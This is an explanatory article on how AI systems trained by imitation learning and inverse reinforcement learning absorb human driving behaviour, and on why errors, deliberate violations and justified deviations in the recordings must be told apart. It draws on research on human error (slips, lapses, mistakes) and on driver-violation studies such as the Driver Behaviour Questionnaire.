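# Separating errors, deliberate violations and justified deviations when AI learns from human conduct

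## How AI learns from recorded conduct, and why the cause of an act matters

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to act as people acted in recorded examples. Engineers use it when a skill is easier to demonstrate than to describe. Driving is the standard example, because most adults can do it but hardly any could write down exactly what they do. Recordings of human driving contain a lot of competent driving, but they also include times when a driver missed a sign, ignored one to save time, or, in a few cases, was right to ignore one.

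An *error* is an unintended failure, such as driving past a stop sign without seeing it. A *deliberate violation* is an intended departure from a rule without a justifying reason, such as rolling past the sign because stopping is a nuisance. A *justified deviation* is an intended departure from a rule for a reason that makes it right in the circumstances, such as driving past the sign because a police officer is waving traffic through.

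### Copying what the driver did

A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did in a situation, kept as training data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats a set of demonstrations as a list of trajectories, each paired with a context. A trajectory contains the states the expert went through and the controls they used, and the context is the task or the surroundings. For a car, one demonstration might be the camera images from a single trip and the driver's steering and braking at each moment.

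A *policy* is a rule, often learned, that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each possible action. For example, a driving policy might be to stop at a particular stop sign nine times in ten and roll through it otherwise.

The simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van this way. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and produced a steering direction. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on each new image, with the person's current steering direction as the correct answer. Afterwards, the network could steer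 by itself at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Current systems are vastly larger, but the training objective has the same shape. For a policy that gives probabilities, as *Physical AI* (2026) sets out, behavioural cloning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

−Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the person did in it, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives that action. The penalty is larger when the policy gives a lower probability to what the person did. The sum has no term for why the person did it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally, so the correct action can be taken directly from the data.

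Pomerleau ran into two limits of this early on. The first was that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training images didn't show how to get back there after drifting off. Pomerleau shifted and rotated every image in software to make 14 extra views from slightly wrong positions, and worked out the correcting steering direction for each. The network thus learned to recover from errors without examples of a person making them. The second limit appeared on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in one direction but swerved about in the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which had predicted the correct steering direction throughout training but was now on the left. Cloning picks up whatever predicts the act, whether or not that was the driver's reason for it.

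The approach has since become ordinary engineering. In end-to-end driving, a learned system turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. This was an obscure experiment a decade ago, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), but Wayve and Tesla now build on it, and Waymo combines it with coded rules and maps. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) calls imitation learning the standard approach for such systems. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 hours of curated driving. That is about nine years of continuous footage, too much for anyone to ask the drivers what they intended on each pass.

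Developers can also train a driving policy without having it copy the paths human drivers took. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) turned real driving logs into interactive simulated traffic, where a policy learned by trial and error. On the nuPlan benchmark, the policy outscored a replay of the human drivers' actions. However, trial and error requires somebody to supply a score for the policy to improve on.

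### Working out what the driver wanted

That score is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how good it is for someone. A driver's reward function might assign a large negative number to a collision, a small negative number to every second of delay, and a small positive number to staying in the right-hand lane. Reward functions can be hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

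*Value inference* uses a person's behaviour to work out what they want or value. For example, a driver who leaves long gaps and seldom overtakes probably values safety more than speed. The main technical form is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which recovers a reward function from demonstrations and then looks for a policy that scores well on it.

Abbeel and Ng's version describes each state s by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another or which lane it is in, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected total of each feature over time under that policy, with later moments counting for less. The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the human driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin,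 computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin is close to zero. One of these policies, or a random mixture of them, then has nearly the same feature totals as the human. If the totals match, the two do about equally well under any weights of limited size, including the true ones, so the method can match the driver's performance without recovering the driver's actual reward function.

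The test was a simulated highway on which the learner's car was faster than all the others. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, while the instruction for "nasty" was "Hit as many other cars as possible." The algorithm reproduced every style. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. Those weights are what one would hope for from a method that infers what people want, but the method does not assess whether they should have it.

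Abbeel and Ng allow for failure by assuming that the expert is trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding". But a policy that matches the driver's totals will include the accidental collisions along with the intended ones. To separate the two, a learner needs some account of how people fail.

### Four ways to pass a stop sign

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 recorded passes through a quiet junction with a stop sign. The driver stops in 340 passes, sees the sign but knowingly rolls through in 620, and misses the sign in 30. In the other 10, the driver sees the sign but drives on because a police officer is waving traffic through. The example assumes that the officer's signal overrides the sign.

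Rolling through is common on real roads too. In Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, cameras recorded junctions across the state for half an hour each, and nearly 50% of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. The statewide rate is probably lower, because the organisation campaigns for cyclists, its partner sells traffic cameras, and they picked places where the community had already raised safety concerns. They also say it is unclear why drivers disobey stop signs far more often at some junctions than at others. Their cameras recorded whether a car stopped, but not the reason.

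The invented junction has the same problem. Suppose the recording contains only each car's position and speed. A driver who never noticed the sign may still slow down a little for the junction. A driver whom the officer waves on may pass at the same speed as an impatient one. So 660 of the 1,000 passes can look much the same in the recording, even though they have three different causes. *RedLight-VLA* makes the related point that a recorded path alone does not explicitly identify the traffic light and stop line that governed the correct action. Its remedy is to train the model to identify them as well. The model then learns which rule was in force, but not whether the driver had seen the light or the line.

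Even the 340 who stop do not all do so for the same reason. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, an observation study of stop signs in California, counts as compliant both drivers who have internalized the norm and drivers who fear a sanction. Both kinds stop at the sign, but one would expect them to behave differently on a road that the police never visit.

It is also hard to infer from a trained model's behaviour what was in its training data. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two driving models at junctions built by inserting stop signs into reconstructions of real streets. The models stopped properly before the line in 10% and 0% of the tests. They may have learned from human drivers who roll through stop signs, the original training data may have held few stop signs, or the artificial scenes may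 have differed too much from the scenes the models were trained on. The test results are not enough to tell which explanation is right. After four rounds of further training with demonstrations that did stop, the rates rose to 90% and 67%, so good examples clearly helped, whatever the original cause.

### What to take from each driver

A learner that knew the causes would treat the 660 passes in three ways.

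The AI should learn what the drivers who missed the sign were trying to do, without copying what they did. They presumably meant to cross safely and would have stopped had they seen the sign, so the AI should learn to stop, even though their recordings do not show them stopping.

The AI should not copy the drivers who rolled through. Recordings of them are still worth keeping, because a car that shares the road with such drivers should expect them to roll.

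The ten passes are worth copying only if the AI also learns their condition, which is that an officer waved the driver on. If the recording leaves the officer out, the AI could instead learn to drive past the sign one time in a hundred, a terrible rule that fits the same passes. Developers do work on recognizing such conditions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives an officer's hand signals at the site of a collision as an example of something the car must interpret in the context of the whole scene.

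Small children can sometimes tell what a person meant to do from a failed attempt. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy while one hand kept slipping off the end. The children tended to do what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen it done. They did not when a mechanical device traced the same movements. According to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, infants also tend to reproduce the goal and skip the particular means when the means looks accidental, as when the adult says "Whoops" instead of "There".

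The evidence that infants link a deviation to the circumstances that caused it is weaker. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, an adult switched on a lamp by touching it with the forehead. Fourteen-month-olds copied this odd method much less often when the adult's hands were occupied, as if they understood that the adult's reason for using the forehead did not apply to them. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* explores perceptual distraction as another explanation for this result. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports no evidence of rational inference.

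The children also had an easier task than a driving model. They could see the repeated effort, hear the "Whoops" and look at the adult's hands, but a log of positions and speeds includes none of these cues. None of the adults did anything that a child ought to refuse to copy, so the experiments don't show how to handle the 620 drivers who rolled through.

### Two questions about the same act

Sorting the passes requires knowing both what this person wanted and what was permitted, which are easy to confuse.

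| The driver | Passes | What did this person want? | Was the act permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 340 | to cross safely, to respect the rule or to avoid a fine | yes |
| knowingly rolls through | 620 | to save time and effort | no |
| misses the sign | 30 | to cross safely, presumably with a stop | no |
| follows the officer's signal | 10 | to do as the officer directed | yes |

A method can identify what a driver wanted without judging whether the act was permitted, or vice versa. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm captured the nasty driver's wishes but did not consider permission. Waymo describes a separate onboard safety system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks them. This check doesn't require a theory of what any human driver wanted, but it must account for exceptions. If it applied the rule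 for a stop sign without an exception for a police officer's directions, it would hold the car at the line while the officer waved it through.

The answers also serve different purposes. Someone building a navigation assistant for one of the 620 may want to know that this driver is impatient, so that the assistant can suggest a faster route. But the driver's impatience doesn't justify a self-driving car rolling through the sign. The size of the group doesn't justify it by itself either, because knowing that 620 drivers in 1,000 do something doesn't tell us whether the other people at the junction accept it.

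## Errors: slips, lapses and mistakes

The 30 drivers who missed the stop sign at the invented junction made an error, because they presumably meant to stop. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) classifies acts by comparing them with the person's intentions. He asks whether the person intended to act at all, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved what the person wanted.

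If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and Reason does not count it as an error. If the actions did not go as planned, the failure is a *slip*, in which the person carries out the right intention wrongly, or a *lapse*, a failure of memory or attention such as forgetting a step. If the actions went as planned but the plan was wrong, the failure is a *mistake*. In everyday speech people call all three mistakes, but error researchers use the word only for the third. Reason's earlier book *Human Error* (1990) also excludes failures due to chance, so a driver whose tyre bursts on a nail has not made an error.

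Calling something an error is therefore a claim about what the person had in mind, and the movement alone is not enough to support it. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed 245 incidents that airline crews had reported to a confidential US database. In 88 of them the aircraft was at the wrong altitude, as a result of 17 slips, 42 lapses and 29 mistakes. In one slip, a captain understood an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. In one lapse, a captain meant to level off at 10,000 feet but forgot because the first officer was doing something distracting. A plot of altitude against time would not show which was the slip and which was the lapse.

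Harm is also a poor guide to error. Reason points out that the outcome of an error depends mostly on the circumstances. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while a similar slip at a nuclear plant's controls can contribute to a disaster. Most errors have no consequences, so a developer who looked for driver errors only in crashes would miss nearly all of them.

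### How a habit takes over

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection, to explain how people come to do things they did not intend. Norman's explanation relies on *schemas*, units of memory that can each direct a piece of skilled action. An intention such as driving home is a high-level schema. It activates lower-level schemas for braking, keeping speed and following the route, and each of these runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. A strongly active schema can run on a poorer match. The details of driving therefore need little attention, so the driver can talk to a passenger.

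It also explains how Norman could set out for the fish shop and arrive home without fish. The route to the shop was nearly the same as the route home, so the trip needed one extra schema, for the turn-off. If that schema was not active enough when he reached the turn-off, he would stay on the familiar route home. "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior," Norman writes, and he calls this a *capture error*.

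Norman traces slips to three sources. The first is the intention, when a person misreads the situation or specifies the action too loosely. For example, a motorcyclist who meant to press the brake with the right foot pushed the gear lever with the left. The second is activation, when a habit or something in view activates an unwanted schema, or when a wanted schema fades and the person forgets the step. The third is triggering, when an active schema runs at the wrong moment or never runs. For example, a runner answered a woman's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" while counting steps and preparing to greet her.

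Many of the incidents fit more than one category, and Norman thinks most slips have several causes. He declined to give frequencies because observers are selective about what they write down. For his personal collection, he used only slips that someone had recorded immediately afterwards, with as much detail as possible about what the person had been thinking.

### Three levels of control

Norman set aside errors of decision-making and problem-solving. To cover those as well, Reason drew on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts, worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory and studied how technicians tracked down faults in electronics. Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control what they do:

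- **Skill-based:** practised actions that run with little conscious attention, such as steering round a familiar bend.
- **Rule-based:** stored solutions to familiar problems, of the form "if this, then that". A driver who sees brake lights ahead and eases off is following such a rule.
- **Knowledge-based:** working out what to do when no stored rule fits, such as how to get past a lorry that has overturned across a junction.

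Which level applies depends on the person as well as the task. A learner changes gear by following rules, while an experienced driver does it by skill and may be unable to explain how.

Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. In a rule-based mistake, a person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person reasons from incomplete or incorrect knowledge. In Alexander's incidents, 76% of the errors were skill-based, 14% rule-based and 10% knowledge-based. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, gives 61%, 27% and 11%. Skill-based errors are the most common because people spend much of their time on routine actions, although any single piece of knowledge-based reasoning is more likely to go wrong than a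 single routine action.

Pressing the wrong pedal is a slip. Jonas, Crump and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in Circumstances Underlying Pedal Errors*, searched detailed records of 5,471 US crashes and found 48 probable cases, 30 of which the driver admitted. Four of the cars had usable data from an event data recorder, which stores readings such as pedal position around the time of a crash. In all four, the driver's foot was on the accelerator while the driver believed it was on the brake.

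The Irish Health and Safety Authority's guide *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* gives forgetting to indicate at a junction as an example of a lapse. Its example of a rule-based mistake is misjudging an overtaking manoeuvre in an unfamiliar, under-powered car. The driver's rule about how long a gap to allow may have worked for years in a faster car, but in this one the gap is too short, even though the driver pulls out as planned.

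A misread speed limit is harder to classify. Reason treats misidentification as a recognition failure and groups it with slips and lapses. Train drivers, for example, occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that point. On this view, a driver who reads 60 as 80 has made a slip of perception. But if the driver then holds a steady 80, they are correctly carrying out a wrong plan, which looks like a mistake.

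SKYbrary's example of a mistake is a commuter who meets a traffic jam, plans a detour, and then finds it closed by roadworks. The commuter's reasoning was sensible, but it relied on a poor understanding of the city's traffic that morning.

### Why errors do not average out

Some errors are like random noise, and a developer can deal with them by collecting more data. For example, small variations in the force and timing of a driver's steering push the car a little to the left or right, and over many drivers they largely cancel out. But most of the errors described so far go in a consistent direction and recur in the same circumstances, so more data will not average them out.

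Habit is one cause of error. James Reason holds that the more often and more recently a person has used a sequence of movements, the more likely it is to intrude when they mean to do something else. People can misapply familiar rules in a similar way. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's list of ways in which people misapply good rules, which includes "first exceptions" and "rule strength". A driver who has had priority at a junction for ten years is therefore most likely to go wrong in the week after the council puts up a stop sign.

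Inattention contributed to 89% of lapses and 80% of slips in Alexander's incidents, but only 39% of mistakes. Interruptions, for example by a flight attendant, led to 20 lapses and no slips. People whose attention is elsewhere can miss things in plain view. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the classic experiment in which people accurately counted the passes in a ball game, but the vast majority failed to notice a woman walking across the court with an umbrella. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, researchers changed the scene at a simulated junction while the driver was looking the other way, and even drivers with normal vision missed some changes. A heavy load makes errors more likely but not inevitable, because drivers have ways to cope with it. *How do drivers mitigate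 the effects of naturalistic visual complexity?* gives slowing down as one of them.

Errors also depend on the place. British railway studies that Reason cites found that a few signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger. This suggests that those signals were hard to see or badly placed, rather than that some drivers were especially careless. Many road drivers would presumably miss a stop sign behind a hedge in the same way.

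To see what this does to an average, suppose that a limit drops from 80 to 60 km/h and that every driver wants to keep to it. Write a driver's recorded speed as

xᵢ = m + bᵢ + εᵢ

where m is the intended 60, εᵢ is random variation around zero, and bᵢ is 20 for a driver who missed the new sign and 0 for one who saw it. With more drivers, the average of the εᵢ shrinks towards zero. The average of the bᵢ settles at 20 times the share of drivers who missed the sign.

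That share can be large. In *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, Harms and Brookhuis (2016) tested whether people noticed a change in an electronic speed limit on a road they had come to know. Only 41.7% were aware of it, though different measures of noticing gave different results. The limit had gone up, so those who missed the change broke no rule. But if the same share missed a reduction from 80 to 60, the average speed would settle near 72, and more recordings would only make that wrong estimate more precise. A majority vote would be worse, giving 80, because most people would have missed the sign.

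Errors of omission are especially likely to go in one direction. Drivers who miss a stop sign drive through, but hardly anyone stops by accident where there is no sign. The 30 passes at the invented junction are therefore not offset by opposite errors, and ten times as much recording would contain about 300. Because these errors follow a pattern, a method that accounts for the pattern may be able to correct for them, as some computational models of human error attempt to do.

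### What errors leave behind

A person's next action sometimes reveals an error. Norman argues that to notice a slip, people have to compare what they did with what they intended at the right level. One van driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead. When the passenger asked what to do, the driver repeated the request several times without noticing the error, apparently checking only that the word was spoken clearly.

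A person who notices a slip tends to correct it quickly. A driver who touches the wrong pedal may lift off and brake within a second, so the recording shows a short burst of acceleration in the wrong place. The recording looks different if the driver doesn't notice. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* proposes looking for drivers who press the accelerator as hard as they would press the brake in an emergency. Asking the driver may not help, because drivers often claim to have been pressing the correct pedal, as *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023) warns after examining 43 such crashes in Britain.

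A lapse may leave no visible trace. Norman notes that failures to act are harder to notice than wrong actions, and that when a person has forgotten both the action and the intention, an onlooker also has little evidence of the lapse. A person making a mistake usually acts smoothly until the result surprises them, as when the driver in the under-powered car sees the oncoming traffic arriving too soon and brakes hard. Without that surprise, the person repeats the mistake until the belief behind it changes, so the driver who read 60 as 80 will probably keep driving at 80 until the next sign.

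Laboratory studies provide some evidence for these differences. Alexander summarises two in which 16 people thought aloud while they worked. In Allwood's 1984 study, they solved statistics problems. In a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, they used a database under two conditions and caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. The table gives the share of errors people failed to notice.

| Source | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
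|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | 13% | 48% | no figure |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |
| SKYbrary | 14% | 27% | 30% |

Mistakes appear harder to notice overall than slips and lapses, but there was hardly any difference in the first condition of the database study, and SKYbrary gives no source for its averages. The way people noticed their errors differed more consistently. In the database study, they caught most slips and lapses by suddenly realising that something was wrong, but they most often noticed knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd.

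People at work may notice far fewer of their own errors than these figures suggest. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer saw nine nurses make 93 medication errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. Omitted doses were the largest group, and the nurses had no routine cross-check that would have revealed them. In Alexander's own incidents, the person who made the error caught it in only 24% of cases, and air traffic control caught 53%. Because crews seldom report an error they correct at once, that sample understates how often people catch their own errors, whereas the laboratory figures tend to overstate it. Crash databases have a similar bias to the incident sample, because they contain the wrong-pedal slips that drivers did not correct in time. Everyday driving logs should contain more of the slips that drivers did correct, along with many lapses that nobody noticed.

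### A limit the driver never saw

Suppose a driver misses a sign that lowers the limit from 80 to 60 and continues at 80. She is driving at the speed she intended. But if she also intended to obey the limit, she failed to do so and therefore made an error, even though a speed camera would record an offence.

In *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, a review of a questionnaire on which drivers report their own errors and violations, De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015) note that police-recorded speeding declines with age, but recorded offences at signs and signals stay about constant after 30. They think older drivers probably often commit the sign and signal offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and ability to divide attention have declined. Harms (2021), in *Information along familiar routes*, likewise argues that drivers who fail to comply with changing traffic information are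 not necessarily unwilling to comply.

Now suppose that the woman would have driven at 80 even if she had seen the sign. This case falls between the categories, because she did not knowingly break the limit, as a deliberate violation requires, but none of her intentions failed either. It differs from the honest error in what she would have done on seeing the sign, which her driving on that stretch of road cannot show. How she drives past signs she has clearly seen would be better evidence. Asking her whether she saw this one is less decisive than it sounds, because drivers take in more than they notice, according to Harms's research as reported in the University of Groningen's *In traffic we see more than we think* (2021).

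A second driver deliberately does 110 in an 80 zone, comes to a bend too fast, aims for the brake, hits the accelerator and leaves the road. The speeding was a deliberate violation and the pedal press was a slip, so the labels have to apply to acts rather than to whole trips. Even a single act can have two labels. The driver planned to get home sooner by speeding, and the plan failed, so by Reason's third question the speeding was also a mistake. The driver intended to break the rule and also misjudged the risk of doing so.

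It is also hard to say how much the speeding contributed to the crash. According to de Winter and colleagues, speeding may physically raise the probability of an accident, or speeding and accidents may both result from something else, such as how much a person drives. Here the speed at least left the driver less time to find the right pedal. A developer who treated the crash as a simple slip might cut the last two seconds from the training data and keep the rest, which would leave what looks like an error-free demonstration of driving at 110 in an 80 zone.

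## Deliberate violations and what drivers report about them

The 620 drivers who rolled through the stop sign at the invented junction saw the sign, knew what it required and did what they meant to do, so slips, lapses and mistakes don't explain their behaviour. James Reason recalls in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his 2008 book, that his interest in such acts began with the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The plant's operators made planning mistakes and one serious slip, letting the reactor's power fall too low. But shortly before the explosions they also deliberately shut down one safety system after another to finish an electrical test.

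The operators' actions fitted their goal, so a theory of attention and memory does little to explain them. An explanation has to cover what the operators wanted, what they had got away with before and what their superiors had asked for. Reason thinks they had probably broken rules without harm in the past, and that they could not do the task they were given without breaking more.

He also traces errors to mental processes that are too loosely specified, as when a habit takes over from a weak intention, and some violations to rules that are too tightly specified. After an accident, managers tend to ban whatever action contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years, while the range needed to finish the job on time may not.

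The remedies also differ. Cutting back a hedge in front of the stop sign would help the 30 drivers who missed the sign but would do nothing about the 620.

### Why people break rules they know

A *routine violation* is a habitual breach of a rule that saves effort, such as rolling through a stop sign at a quiet intersection. Reason compares it to the muddy tracks people wear across the grass of a city park because the planned paths take too long. Routine violations are common where the rule is clumsy and hardly anybody punishes a breach or rewards compliance.

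An *optimising violation* serves some goal other than the task itself. A driver's task is to get from A to B, but he may also enjoy the speed or take out his aggression on other people. Reason notes that drivers who do this are usually men.

People commit *situational violations* when a job is, or seems, impossible to do within the rules. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were so short that they could be connected only when the buffers met and compressed, so the shunters stood there anyway, and several died each year. A delivery driver who can keep to the schedule only by speeding is in a similar position.

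An *exceptional violation* happens in circumstances the person has never met. Reason describes pipeline inspectors who saw a colleague collapse from poisonous fumes in a pit. Their training was to radio for help and stay out, but they jumped in and were overcome too. On the road, an example would be a driver who sees smoke ahead in a tunnel and turns round against the traffic.

Reason counts a deliberate deviation as a violation whether or not it was justified, so his situational and exceptional kinds include some justified deviations.

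One kind can also turn into another. A person who first breaks a rule because there seems to be no other way may find that breaking it is easier, and keep doing it until it becomes part of their skilled routine. A driver who has rolled through the same stop sign five hundred times may no longer decide to do it. Rolling through has become a practised sequence, like the one that took Norman home without his fish. Norman, though, had wanted the fish, while this driver gets what they want and would see nothing to correct.

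When people do weigh the benefits and risks of a violation, Reason thinks the balance often favours committing it. The driver saves time or has some fun immediately, while a crash or a fine is remote and unlikely. Habitual violators also tend to overestimate their control over a risky situation and underestimate the chance of harm. They are more often young men, and they may be fairly experienced and not especially prone to error. A developer who selected training data for skilful car control would therefore not exclude the violators, and might even give them a larger share of the data.

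Fear of punishment may matter less than one would expect. Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea oil platform. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variation in violating, while a model with four other factors accounted for 64%. Combining the two raised this only to 67%. But one of the four factors was people's own estimate of how likely they were to commit violations, so some of that model's success came from asking people what they were going to do. The findings also come from oil platform workers and may not hold for drivers.

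### Predicting an intention to speed

Traffic psychologists have mostly studied the motives behind violations with the *theory of planned behaviour*, which Icek Ajzen developed as a general account of how attitudes lead to action. As Elliott, Armitage and Baughan (2004) explain in *Applications of the theory of planned behaviour to drivers' speeding behaviour*, it holds that what people do depends on their intention and on how much control they think they have. The intention in turn depends on three things:

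- **Attitude:** whether the person thinks doing it would be good or bad.
- **Subjective norm:** whether the person thinks that people who matter to them would approve.
- **Perceived control:** how far the person feels able to do it.

Parker, Manstead and colleagues (1992), in *Intention to commit driving violations*, applied the theory to drink-driving, speeding, following too closely and risky overtaking. According to Parker's *Intentions to violate*, interviewers questioned 881 drivers in four English towns. Each driver read a short scenario for each violation, with a line drawing so that everyone would picture the same scene. Drivers then answered questions about what would happen as a result, who would approve, how much they cared about those people's views, how much control they would have and whether they intended to commit such a violation.

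The interviewers asked drivers about approval from six people or groups: their same-sex friends, their partner, their family, the police, the "typical young male driver" and other drivers on the road. The six came from a pilot study, in which drivers had seen three of them as approving of the violations and three as disapproving.

Elliott and his co-authors report that the three factors together accounted for 47% of the variation in intentions to drive 10 mph over the limit in a 30 mph zone. Across all four violations, subjective norm (drivers' beliefs about what others would think) was more strongly related to intention than attitude (their own view of the act). In *Determinants of intention to commit driving violations*, Parker, Manstead and colleagues (1992) also found that some attitudes distinguished the younger drivers in this sample, who as a group have more accidents, from the older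 ones.

In later work at Manchester University, *The origins and consequences of violations*, Parker suggests that how a violation makes the driver feel may matter as much as its practical advantages, and notes that people drive differently with a passenger in the car. Drivers don't always recognise these influences at first. In interviews for Transport Scotland's *External Factors Influencing Driving Behaviours*, most people defended their illegal driving by saying they were experienced and "in control", but many conceded that other people sometimes influenced them.

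The theory predicts what people say about their speeding much better than it predicts their speed. In a 1997 study that Elliott and colleagues review, Parker measured the speeds of 726 drivers on real roads and later interviewed 318 of them. The theory accounted for 56% to 63% of the variation in the speeding they reported, but only 10% to 11% of the variation in their measured speeds. Part of the gap may come from measuring each driver at single points on the road, which is unreliable. When Elliott and colleagues recorded 74 people over a whole simulated route, the theory added 24 percentage points to the 19% of variation that age, sex and mileage already explained. The gap may also exist partly because people give consistent answers within one interview, whatever they do on the road.

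### What the questionnaire separates

Reason and colleagues at Manchester developed the *Driver Behaviour Questionnaire* (DBQ), in which drivers report how often they do various things wrong, to test whether errors and violations are distinct. *Errors and violations on the roads* (Reason, Manstead and colleagues, 1990) reports the first large DBQ study, which gave 520 drivers a list of 50 items. One item that has since caused problems is "Hit something when reversing that you had not previously seen". Other versions include items on speeding, failing to notice a priority sign, not checking the mirrors and texting at the wheel.

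The researchers then looked for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, using a method called principal component analysis. If xⱼ is a driver's answer to item j, the method first finds the weighted sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

that varies most from driver to driver, for weights of a fixed overall size. It then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers usually adjust the results afterwards so that each sum depends mainly on a few items, and then look at those items to decide what the sum measures. If people who often speed also tend to follow too closely, but are no more likely than others to miss priority signs, then speeding and close following will end up in one group and missed signs in another.

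The behaviours drivers reported fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women. Women reported more harmless lapses, though the researchers noted that they may have just been more honest. The researchers concluded that errors and violations have different psychological causes. Violations need social and motivational explanations, while errors can be explained by how people process information.

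Later studies confirmed the age difference. De Winter and colleagues cite correlations between age and violations of −.44 among 1,657 drivers and −.46 among 3,908, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

The DBQ's categories differ slightly from those Reason uses elsewhere, because the questionnaire divides unintended acts partly by how dangerous they are. PACTS's *The 9th Westminster lecture on transport safety* (1998), which summarises ten years of the Manchester work, describes "errors" as potentially dangerous mistakes and "lapses" as usually harmless but irritating. This distinction is useful for road safety, but it doesn't separate a failure of memory from a bad plan.

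A more basic problem is that the analysis groups answers to items the researchers had already classed as errors or violations. Rothengatter, in *Errors and violations as factors in accident causation*, calls the distinction arbitrary, because there is no usable classification of how people ought to drive, and objects that research on violations assumes in advance which behaviour belongs on which side. He has a point. Somebody who reports speeding "nearly all the time" presumably does it knowingly, but a driver who missed the sign for the 60 limit would not report speeding on that road at all. However, the method did not force the answers to divide roughly along the line the researchers had in mind, so the fact that they did is some evidence for the distinction.

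The finer divisions are much less well supported. Researchers have found two, three or four groups, and the DBQ has no official scoring system. De Winter and colleagues analysed answers from 975 newly licensed drivers and found that one version of a standard test for the number of groups gave three, while another gave between eight and eleven. They prefer two groups, errors and violations, because these almost always appear and match an older distinction between what a driver can do and is willing to do.

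Critics have also asked whether the same items measure the same thing in different people. According to one analysis of a Finnish version with four groups of items, the items measured different things in men and women, and in different age groups. De Winter found almost the same pattern for both sexes in a British version with two groups of items.

The split between errors and violations also appears outside Europe. In *Correlates of self-reported driving aberrations in Tehran*, Sahebi, Nassiri and de Winter (2019) surveyed 712 drivers at car washes and vehicle inspection centres and found one group of errors and two of violations, one for speeding and one for other violations. Drivers who scored higher on speeding violations reported more speeding tickets. Drivers from poorer districts had lower violation scores, which the researchers read as a sign that affluence makes deviant driving possible.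 In *Updating the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)*, Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2026) found that scores on a new Spanish version differed by gender, age and cultural background.

### Do violators crash more?

Violations and errors may differ in their consequences as well as their causes. Parker, Reason and colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 drivers for *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (1995) and found that a tendency to commit violations predicted accidents, but a tendency to make errors or have lapses did not.

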